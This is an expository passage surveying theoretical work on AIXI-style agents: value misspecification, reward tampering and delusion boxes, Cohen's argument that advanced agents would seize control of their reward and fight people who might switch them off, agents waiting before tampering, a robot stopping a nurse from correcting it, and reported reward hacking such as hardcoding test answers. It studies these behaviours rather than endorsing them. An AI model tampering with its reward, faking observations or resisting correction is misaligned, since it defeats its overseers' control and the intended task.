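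If the nurse finds out and withholds the reward, AIXI discards the silence rule at once, but the patient may already have died. A designer who foresaw a case like this could have prevented the mistake by including a similar one in training. More quiet nights in training would not have helped. Even a rule that predicts the nurse's rewards perfectly may not match what the nurse wants, which makes reward tampering possible.

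### When are small errors harmless?

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied what happens when an agent passes a slightly imperfect test of its values. Human values give each state of the world a score, and so do the agent's. Researchers check that the two sets of scores are close enough, then let the agent optimise the world for its own scores. Cross and colleagues call the agent's scores catastrophic if enough optimisation is certain to drive the human score to its lowest possible value, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation.

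In their railway example, an agent controls two switches at a junction:

| Trains | Human score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but a powerful optimiser will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues proved that if scores run from 0 to 1 and people consider no state perfect, a test that allows even one wrong state can pass catastrophic scores. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so the test's error rate would have to be below one in a million.

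Errors are less dangerous when many states are perfect. Suppose people give the top score to 100 out of 1,000 states and use at least three different scores. Scores that make catastrophe certain must then be wrong about at least 101 states, because they must underrate all 100 perfect states and overrate a terrible one. A test that allows errors in up to 10% of states therefore rules out certain catastrophe. It doesn't guarantee a good result, because the agent might rate a terrible state as highly as the perfect ones and happen to choose it.

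No such test is strict enough when states are continuous, because for any tolerance above zero, Cross and colleagues can construct catastrophic scores that pass it. They add a narrow spike in the score at the state people consider worst and make small adjustments elsewhere. If the spike covers 0.1% of the possible states, a check of 100 random states misses it about 90% of the time.

Their third model assumes that the agent cares about everything people care about but trades them off differently. Suppose people value a state at $2a + b$, while the agent values it at $a + 2b$. If the available combinations of $(a, b)$ are (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), people prefer the first, which is worth 20 to them, but the agent chooses the last, which is worth only 10 to them. If the combinations are (10, 8), (9, 9) and (8, 10), the agent again chooses the last, which is worth 26 to people, while their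 own favourite is worth 28.

The general result depends on the frontier, the set of combinations where improving one thing means giving up some of another. The agent always moves towards the frontier, so its errors do little harm if people value every point there highly. But if they consider some point on it terrible, some scores will make the agent choose that point.

These theorems show only that catastrophic scores exist, and Cross and colleagues say that the spiked ones are not particularly natural. Estimating how likely training is to produce catastrophic scores would require a prior over possible scores. Cross and colleagues point out that even under a prior that favours simple scores, the choice of universal machine can make any particular set of scores as likely or unlikely as one wishes.

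### How much would designers have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approached the problem by counting bits. In their setup, a designer has a true reward $r^*$ but can give the agent only a substitute $\hat r$, fixed in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its world works and maximises the substitute. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

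Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an untrained robot with a superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary goal. The untrained robot acts at random, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to achieve its goal. The average true reward from competently pursuing an unrelated goal, written $\overline V$, is therefore close to zero, well below that of the untrained robot. They call an outcome catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two values.

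They proved that avoiding catastrophe requires the substitute to carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \overline V + \tfrac{\overline\sigma}{2}\right)$$

Here $\overline\sigma$ measures how much the true reward varies when the agent pursues an unrelated goal. The function $D(a \,\|\, b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. A capable agent that tries to bring about a given outcome has some chance of success, averaged over the worlds it might be in, and $p$ is the highest such chance for any outcome. Describing one good outcome achieves little if the agent can't reach it, so the substitute has to cover about $1/p$ alternatives.

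With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.01$, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is a lot but not impossible. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. For $D$ alone to reach a terabyte, the 0.01 would have to shrink to about the chance of tossing 16 trillion heads in a row. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

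The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. A second version gives each group of similar outcomes a single reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. Human values don't seem to work like this. Someone who knows that a famine in one country is bad can infer that a famine in another country is bad too. If a million-bit program captured everything people value, a designer who had it could convey the true reward exactly in a million bits. The result therefore supports a warning about values that can't be described briefly, but it doesn't show that human values can't be. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

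Their example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid doesn't depend on the bit count. The agent gets more reward when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer can forbid this trick once somebody has noticed it, but can't list every such trick in advance.

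An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get such a change accepted. Greater skill makes an agent with a badly chosen reward more dangerous, which matters for the advice to bring an AGI as close to AIXI as possible. Marklund and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, even a little information about the true reward is enough for some limited degree of optimisation to do better than acting at random. They call this Goldilocks' law, though it doesn't specify the right degree of optimisation.

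Their theorems apply most directly to a reward program that someone writes once and never changes. A person who watches an AIXI-style agent and decides each reward can respond to surprises. Marklund and colleagues expect such continual feedback to reduce the burden on designers, who can correct what they see and answer the agent's questions. Designers could instead judge actions directly, as when an AI system learns to imitate people. But the main attraction of a consequentialist reward is that designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

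### Whose reward?

All of this assumes a single set of values. Marklund and colleagues assume one designer with one true reward, and Cross and colleagues assume one human score for each state. AIXI's formula likewise allows only one reward value per cycle. When people disagree, someone has to combine their preferences before the signal reaches the agent.

Majority voting can fail to produce a goal. Suppose Ann ranks three plans A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are circular, so no reward can represent them.

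John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group can avoid such circles by adding up its members' utilities. If each person's preferences and the group's all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. If Ann wants a shared robot to clean by day and Ben wants it to clean by night, the robot cleans by day when Ann's weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4, and by night when the weights are swapped. Measuring how strongly each of them feels doesn't avoid choosing the weights, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, and somebody has to decide how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's.

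Unless someone decides what an AGI ought to value, the people who control its reward channel will determine what it pursues. Suppose Ann and Ben can each send any reward they like to a cleaning robot run by AIXI. If Ann sends 1 for each daytime clean and Ben sends 5 for each nighttime clean, AIXI will clean at night, and Ann will have a reason to raise her reward to 10.

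## What would a perfect reward maximiser do to the source of its reward?

Ann and Ben can both send the cleaning robot its reward. If the robot can reach the same channel, it can send the reward itself. Even if Ann and Ben settled their differences and the designers found a rule that rewarded exactly what people want in every situation, some physical process would still have to deliver the reward, such as a person pressing a button or a program reading a sensor. AIXI maximises the number it receives, whatever the designers meant by it.

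Reward tampering means gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and kept pressing it even when they could have eaten. Researchers call similar behaviour in machines wireheading. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on a later version of the idea.

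### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, added a device to AIXI's world to study this. The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent sends it. If the world produces observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the program the agent chose as part of its latest action. At first, the program simply copies its input. The agent has to learn from experience that part of its action changes what it sees.

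Ring and Orseau compared four agents that all plan like AIXI but have different aims:

| Agent | What earns it a high score | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward in its percepts | Sets the reward to 1 forever |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, preferably soon | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
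| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Doesn't use it consistently |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone gives at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes that honest work would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, or about 0.77 when $\bar r$ is 0.7.

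The goal-seeking agent can choose the box at a much lower probability $P$ that the box exists. Suppose its goal is to see the view from a mountain top, and its score halves with every step it takes. Climbing takes 10 steps, while faking the view takes 3. Climbing is then worth $2^{-10}$ and faking $P \times 2^{-3}$, so the agent prefers faking if $P$ exceeds 1/128. Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, but replacing reward with a utility function doesn't prevent the agent from faking its observations if the function scores only what it observes.

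The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it learns nothing new about the world from the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the most suitable kind of agent for an AGI. It would not deceive itself, but it would have no reason to use its knowledge for anyone's benefit, and it might take a hospital apart to learn how it works.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the world to read and rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets its own input to 0. A reward-seeking agent with the box gets full reward exactly as long as its original program keeps running, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about survival, whatever its designers meant to reward. They showed this for an agent that already knows its world, and they expect a learning agent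 to eventually behave similarly. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because they could not prove all of them rigorously.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see when they use the box, so they cannot see approaching danger. A reward-seeking agent has to replace only one number, its reward, so it can keep watching for threats.

Daniel Dewey argued in the same year that AIXI-like agents will find and alter whatever part of the world generates their rewards. If people hand out the rewards, the agent has a reason to replace them with something that gives rewards more reliably. For example, it would get more reward from a brick resting on the "1" button than from a teacher who gives 1 for good work and 0 for bad work. The argument requires only that the agent have enough power over its surroundings, with no need for a special device.

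### Two explanations for the same rewards

The delusion box assumes that the agent has already learned how to control its inputs. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that ordinary evidence can lead an agent to tamper with its reward, because nothing it observes can rule out that people wanted the reward itself to be sent.

In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The box removes any difficulty in expressing human values, but after a year of normal operation, two hypotheses still fit all the rewards the agent has received. The display hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the display, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number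 the camera sees.

The agent can tell the hypotheses apart by putting a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the display shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the display hypothesis is false.

In the hospital ward example, further evidence could correct the robot, because the nurse's next reward would refute the silence rule. Here, further evidence makes things worse, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. An experiment can therefore refute the display hypothesis in favour of the camera hypothesis, but not the reverse.

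In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. Its prior doesn't favour the display hypothesis so strongly that the camera hypothesis isn't worth testing.
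4. Testing costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI considers every computable hypothesis and takes full account of the value of information, so the assumptions about hypotheses and planning hold for it by definition. They are less certain for an AGI. Cohen supports them by describing an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points and check its guesses. But he has also designed an agent that doesn't plan rationally in this sense, which he thinks could make it safe.

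Testing with a sheet of paper loses little reward, but some agents have no equivalent test. A chess program can only move pieces, and it is hard to see which moves would reveal whether a computer is scoring the game. Any reward lost to testing also matters more to an agent that counts only its next five rewards. Limiting the horizon by time instead of by number of rewards is less secure, because an agent that cares only about the next hour might be able to stop the clock before the hour is up.

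### Could the prior favour the intended hypothesis?

Cohen accepts that his argument fails for a chess program, where "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and the software that records the result. But an AGI that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already has the camera in its model of the world, so a hypothesis in which the reward comes from the camera instead of the display is only a slightly longer program.

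How much of an advantage would the display hypothesis need? Suppose honest work pays 0.7 per step. Covering the display pays 1 per step under the camera hypothesis and nothing under the display hypothesis. Trying it gains 0.3 in each of the $m$ remaining steps if the camera hypothesis is true, and loses 0.7 once if it is false. If the display hypothesis has a program $d$ bits shorter, the test is worthwhile when

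$$0.3\,m > 0.7 \times 2^d$$

At one step per second, an advantage of 10 bits deters an agent that plans up to 40 minutes ahead. With 30 bits the limit rises to 79 years, and with 40 bits to about 81,000 years.

So a modest advantage could prevent deliberate tests, but not accidental ones. If a reflection makes the camera read 0.9 when the display shows 0.6, and the agent receives 0.9, it gets evidence that its reward comes from the camera without having set up a test. A version of the display hypothesis can survive by treating the reflection as an exception, but its program has to describe that exception, which removes some of the advantage.

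One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal, such as a button press. The camera hypothesis would then need only a small addition: reward equals what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. He allowed that many such complications might make the hypothesis too unlikely to be worth testing, and he would like researchers to look into this.

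Designers of an AIXI-style agent could also choose a reference machine on which the intended hypothesis has a short program, but they would have to describe that hypothesis in the agent's terms. It is easy to describe a number on a display this way and very hard to describe "how good the world is", which is what the number stands for. Even then, the agent would behave well only because it was wrong about where its reward comes from and had no reason to find out. That conflicts with the norm of open-mindedness, the best-supported part of the case for the universal prior.

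### When does tampering pay?

Once the agent accepts the camera hypothesis, it can treat tampering as an ordinary gamble. Suppose honest work still yields a reward of 0.7 per step. Tampering takes two steps with no reward, after which it yields 1 per step with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Over $m$ steps, the expected reward is $0.7m$ for honest work and $0.9(m-2)$ for tampering.

| Horizon $m$ | Honest work | Tampering |
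|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 70.0 | 88.2 |

Tampering wins once the horizon exceeds 9. More generally, if honest work pays $r$, tampering succeeds with probability $p$ and the preparation takes $c$ steps, tampering wins when

$$m > \frac{pc}{p-r}$$

provided that $p$ is greater than $r$. If $p$ is no greater than $r$, tampering doesn't win at any horizon.

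Designers could therefore deter this agent by setting the reward for honest work at 0.95. But if the agent becomes skilled enough to succeed 99% of the time, tampering again has a higher expected reward than honest work at any horizon above 49.5. Only a reward of 1 for honest work completely removes the incentive to tamper, and if the agent gets 1 whatever it does, it can't learn anything from the reward.

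A patient agent may also wait before tampering. For example, an agent with 100 steps left might have a 0.6 chance of tampering successfully now and a 0.9 chance after 20 steps of honest work. Tampering immediately is then worth 58.8, working honestly throughout is worth 70, and working honestly for 20 steps before tampering is worth 84.2. An agent that takes the last option behaves exactly like an honest one for those 20 steps.

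### From tampering to conflict with people

The hosts asked Cohen why a clever agent wouldn't do something harmless, such as put a sheet of paper in front of a camera or change the number in its own memory, and leave the world alone. He answered that people would notice and switch it off. To control its reward for long, the agent would therefore have to control anyone who might interfere.

The agent would keep adding defences even once it was fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter write in their article in The Decoder that it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, which would put it in competition with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Suppose a billion steps remain, and further defences would raise the chance of keeping full reward throughout from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. If failure means getting nothing, the defences are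 worth 900 units of expected reward. AIXI has no reason to leave that energy for growing food unless doing so would earn it more reward.

The assumptions about power are harder to judge than the ones about belief. Nobody has shown whether an agent that can only print text has a route to lasting control. The assumption about winning covers only contests the agent can win. People start with control of the factories, the power stations and the off switch, which may be enough to beat a more capable agent, just as a good amateur can beat a grandmaster who has given up a queen. An attempt that might fail also puts the agent's existing reward at risk, as in the worked example.

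Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would try to interfere with the source of its reward, since it would expect people to shut it down. If he is right, good behaviour from weaker agents is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

He also doubts that other advanced reward maximisers could act as guards. The agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Rewarding one agent for thwarting another seems unstable to him, because whichever agent first gained an advantage could use it to win outright.

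### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose changing how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose a program computes the reward, and let $R_k$ be the version installed at step $k$ and $s_k$ the state of the world that the agent predicts for that step. An ordinary reward maximiser and an agent of their kind rank plans by different totals:

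$$\underbrace{\sum_k R_k(s_k)}_{\text{ordinary agent}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_k R_{\text{now}}(s_k)}_{\text{current-reward-function agent}}$$

An agent could plan to replace its reward program with one that always returns 1. The ordinary agent counts those future rewards, so in the worked example it values the plan at $0.9(m-2)$. The other agent uses its current reward program to evaluate the same future, in which it does no work, so it values the plan at 0 and prefers honest work at every horizon.

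This is a good answer to tampering with the reward program, but the agent can still tamper with the program's inputs. If today's program rewards camera images of a clean floor, it also rewards taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. The 2019 paper treats input tampering as a separate problem that needs its own design principle. If the program scores the floor as the agent's model represents it, the photograph no longer helps, but the designers then have to identify what represents the floor in that model.

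The design can also discourage correction. A nurse might plan to fix a robot's reward program because it wrongly rewards silence. The ward would be noisier after the fix, and the current program may score that as a loss. A robot that foresees this has a reason to stop the nurse. A robot that plans as though its program will never change has no such reason, but it may make plans that it later abandons.

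AIXI can't use this method, because it receives rewards without having the function that produces them. When a person decides each reward, or a magic box displays it, AIXI has no program to apply to imagined futures.

### Does a trained system want reward?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that reinforcement learning normally produces systems that seek reward. He argues that reward in training strengthens whatever led up to it. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly. In their basic form, the adjustment after each action is

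$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to action $a$ in situation $s$. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time. A large reward that the system could have received but didn't has no effect on the network. AIXI, by contrast, can choose an action because of a reward it only predicts.

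Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of noticing and collecting rubbish. Later, the robot understands that it could press the button itself, but that doing so would turn it into a button-presser that no longer collects rubbish. Since training has made it care about rubbish, it leaves the button alone.

One objection is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants but did not make this their main goal.

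Cohen answered this in his interview with Hear This Idea, saying he finds it hard to believe that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. An agent that faces unfamiliar tasks has to treat some observation, such as a score on a screen, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it can interfere with that observation. Evolution is also slow and selects only among lives people actually live. It hasn't had time to adapt human desires to sperm banks, whereas a training program with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations before they arise.

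Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking spontaneously. He grants that AIXI explicitly maximises reward, but denies that it is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. If he is right, following advice to make a trained system more like AIXI could give the system a new motive to tamper with its reward.

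In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that trained models often exploit flaws in how their work is scored, a behaviour usually called reward hacking. A coding model might write the expected answers into its program to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is good evidence that capable systems find gaps between a score and the intended task. It is weaker evidence that they want the score for its own sake, because a system that only wanted to pass the tests would do the same. Even a model that mentions reward in its written reasoning may just mean doing well. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, models trained on progressively more serious kinds of cheating rewrote their own reward function in well under 1% of trials. These findings bear only indirectly on AIXI, because its motive follows from its formula, while researchers have to infer a trained model's motives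 from what it does.

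## Does a utility function do better than a reward signal?

AIXI's motive to tamper comes from one part of its formula, the sum of rewards, and designers could put something else there. A utility function scores a whole history, so nobody has to send the agent a number in every cycle. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter define an agent that follows the policy

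$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\,[\,u(h)\,]$$

where $h$ is the complete history, which may go on forever, and the expected value uses the universal prior $\xi$. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which $u$ adds up discounted rewards.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent receives utility only the first time it takes a certain action, and the utility at step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$. Waiting from step 10 to step 11 raises the utility from 0.9 to about 0.909, and waiting one more step always helps, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Discounting the utility by $0.9^t$ solves the problem, because the best time to act is then step 4.

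Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous. If two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close, however they differ afterwards. Discounted rewards meet this condition because distant rewards make up only a tiny share of the largest possible total.

Requiring the utility function to be continuous guarantees that a best policy exists, but it excludes some goals that people might want. A utility of 1 for never lying and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a lie after a million honest cycles still changes the utility from 1 to 0. An agent that can stay honest nevertheless has a best policy, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for one to exist. Designers could restore continuity by making the penalty for a lie shrink over time, but late lies would then barely reduce utility.

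### What is a history worth if it stops?

The utility function also has to assign values to histories that end. AIXI's prior includes programs that print some percepts and then stop printing, so its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. For example, they might be 0.5 for a green light and 0.3 for a red one, with the remaining 0.2 assigned to no percept.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximises reward behaves as though death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

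Wyeth and Hutter propose instead that the missing 0.2 represents ignorance. Some hypotheses stop making predictions, but the world may continue, so the probability of a red light is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. They consider an agent that again uses maximin, but applies it only to the missing probability, judging each policy by the least favourable probabilities in the permitted range.

Their "perilous" environment shows how the two readings differ. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the environment stops before paying. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 collects the reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. If stopping means death, that policy is worth

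$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If stopping is interpreted as ignorance, the worst outcome is the lowest possible reward, which is 1 in this environment. Always taking action 2 then yields at least 1 in every cycle and sometimes 2, for a total of 4/3, so the risky action becomes the better one. A third option is to rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which makes the agent ignore the risk and value the same policy at 2.

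The choice of reading also determines what happens if designers subtract 2 from every reward:

| Reading of the missing probability | Rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death | −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | −1 and 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

Subtracting a constant from the rewards shouldn't change a rational agent's choice, since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. But on the death reading, it reverses the ranking of plans, because it lowers the reward in every cycle the agent lives through but leaves death at 0, which penalises plans that last longer. Under worst-case evaluation, the ranking stays the same because every plan effectively lasts equally long.

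Martin and colleagues proved that if all rewards are negative, an agent that already knows its world will take an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available.

An agent that has to learn about its world faces a further problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe world and to one that kills it 10% of the time in each cycle, and it is actually in the dangerous one. If it survives for 20 cycles, the probability it gives to the dangerous world falls from 50% to about 11%, and its estimate of the risk per cycle falls from 5% to about 1%. An agent becomes convinced that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them, so one that has always stayed away from a cliff gets no false reassurance about jumping.

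Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an AGI would destroy itself once it became capable enough instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk. For example, an AGI that expected its owners to restart it might first try to stop them.

Neither reading is clearly right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. The two readings agree if rewards can be 0 but never negative, as in the usual version of AIXI, so that version can't be used to decide between them.

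Worst-case evaluation has a computational advantage. If a program can approach a continuous, non-negative utility from below, a program can also approach the best achievable worst-case value from below, so no estimate exceeds the true value. On the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter think the result could help show that AIXI*tl* converges, though it doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's finding that an almost optimal AIXI is limit computable.

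A utility function at least lets designers state what a history that ends is worth, and so decide explicitly how much an AGI's own survival should matter. In ordinary AIXI, they make this judgement without noticing when they choose the range of rewards.

### An aim that needs no teacher

One way to specify the utility function is to build a single aim into the agent's definition. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent whose only aim is to explore its world as well as possible. It needs no rewards or teacher, and it never has to trade exploration against another goal.

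Researchers have defined "knowledge" in two ways. An entropy-seeking agent looks for percepts it considers improbable, while an information-seeking agent looks for percepts that change its beliefs about which world it is in. The two aims coincide if every possible world is deterministic. Leike and Hutter point out that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent in a random world.

Suppose an agent can either toss a fair coin or open a box that it is 90% sure is empty. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit and opening the box has about 0.47, so the entropy-seeking agent prefers the coin, however often it has tossed it. The information-seeking agent opens the box, because it already knows the coin is fair and would learn nothing from another toss.

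Even the better definition gives an AGI a questionable aim. In the earlier trap-world example, the agent can learn only by pressing button B, so an information-seeking agent with enough time will press it, even though that may end all reward. The agent doesn't need a teacher because Orseau has already decided what it should value. That decision is a substantive norm, and the mathematics of exploration doesn't justify it.

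### Pointing at things in the world

Most aims that people might give an AGI concern the world outside it. A utility function over histories, meaning entire sequences of actions and observations, can fail to capture those aims and still reward an agent for faking its observations. Alex Mennen raised this objection to an earlier proposal for such a function in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012).

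Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its world from its history, and then applies the utility function to what the model implies is happening. He compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can neither see nor hear them. He cares about the dogs, so a convincing film of happy dogs would not satisfy him. In his version, the model is the single most probable program $q_0$, which may include random events, and

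$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the program's internal states.

Suppose a robot on a hospital ward has a utility equal to the probability that no patient is in distress, which is currently 0.6. If it blocks its own microphone, it will hear silence. But its model includes the blocked microphone, so the silence is not evidence that the patients are fine, and the probability stays at 0.6. Fetching a nurse would raise the probability to 0.95, so the robot does that.

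The aim comes entirely from the designers, who have to define "distress" before they know what the learned model will look like. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, images and recordings, and having it look for matching structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A false match could be worse. For example, recordings of crying patients might lead the robot to a structure that represents the sound of crying instead of the distress.

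Hibbard accepts that his method can't work in arbitrary environments, because it requires designers to know something about the world in advance. AIXI assumes no such knowledge, and its designers would have to find the patients in every program that fits its history, not just in one model. Hibbard shows his agents avoiding self-delusion in two simple examples but offers no general proof.

### When the agent's model changes

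A successful match may not last if the agent changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent's ontology, its scheme of what exists, has changed.

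He suggests translating the old utility function into the new model. Each new state corresponds to one or more old states, with probabilities chosen so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, then learns it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one. The middle place of the five corresponded about equally to the two middle places of the four. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

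The same translation is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, it would now value the second place at 1 and the third at about 0.5, although nobody had said that the third place was half as good. If the designers had wanted the agent three steps from the left-hand entrance, which used to mean the right-hand end, the translation would still send it to that end, which is now four steps away. We can't tell from the two models' structure which description the designers had in mind.

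De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. Nate Soares later discussed the problem that the method addresses, using the example of a machine that makes diamonds. If its designers define carbon in terms of atoms, the machine still has to recognise carbon after it learns about protons and neutrons.

AIXI avoids ontological crises because its goal depends only on reward, which is part of its percepts, and those percepts stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about changes in the world and reward is only a stand-in for them. The same reliance on reward gives AIXI its motive to tamper with the reward signal.

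### Learning the utility function

Writing the utility function by hand may be hopeless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are too complex and too implicit to express as a mathematical function. Evolution produced many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, which arose at different times and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason not to expect designers to write the function down, but weaker evidence that no such function exists, since a utility function over histories can also depend on context.

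Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should learn its utility function. His value learner starts with a probability for each of many candidate functions and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. *Value learners & wireheading* explains how the agent then chooses: it weights each possible future by how likely its action is to bring that future about, and scores it by the utility functions it would believe in if that future happened. In symbols, it maximises

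$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$$

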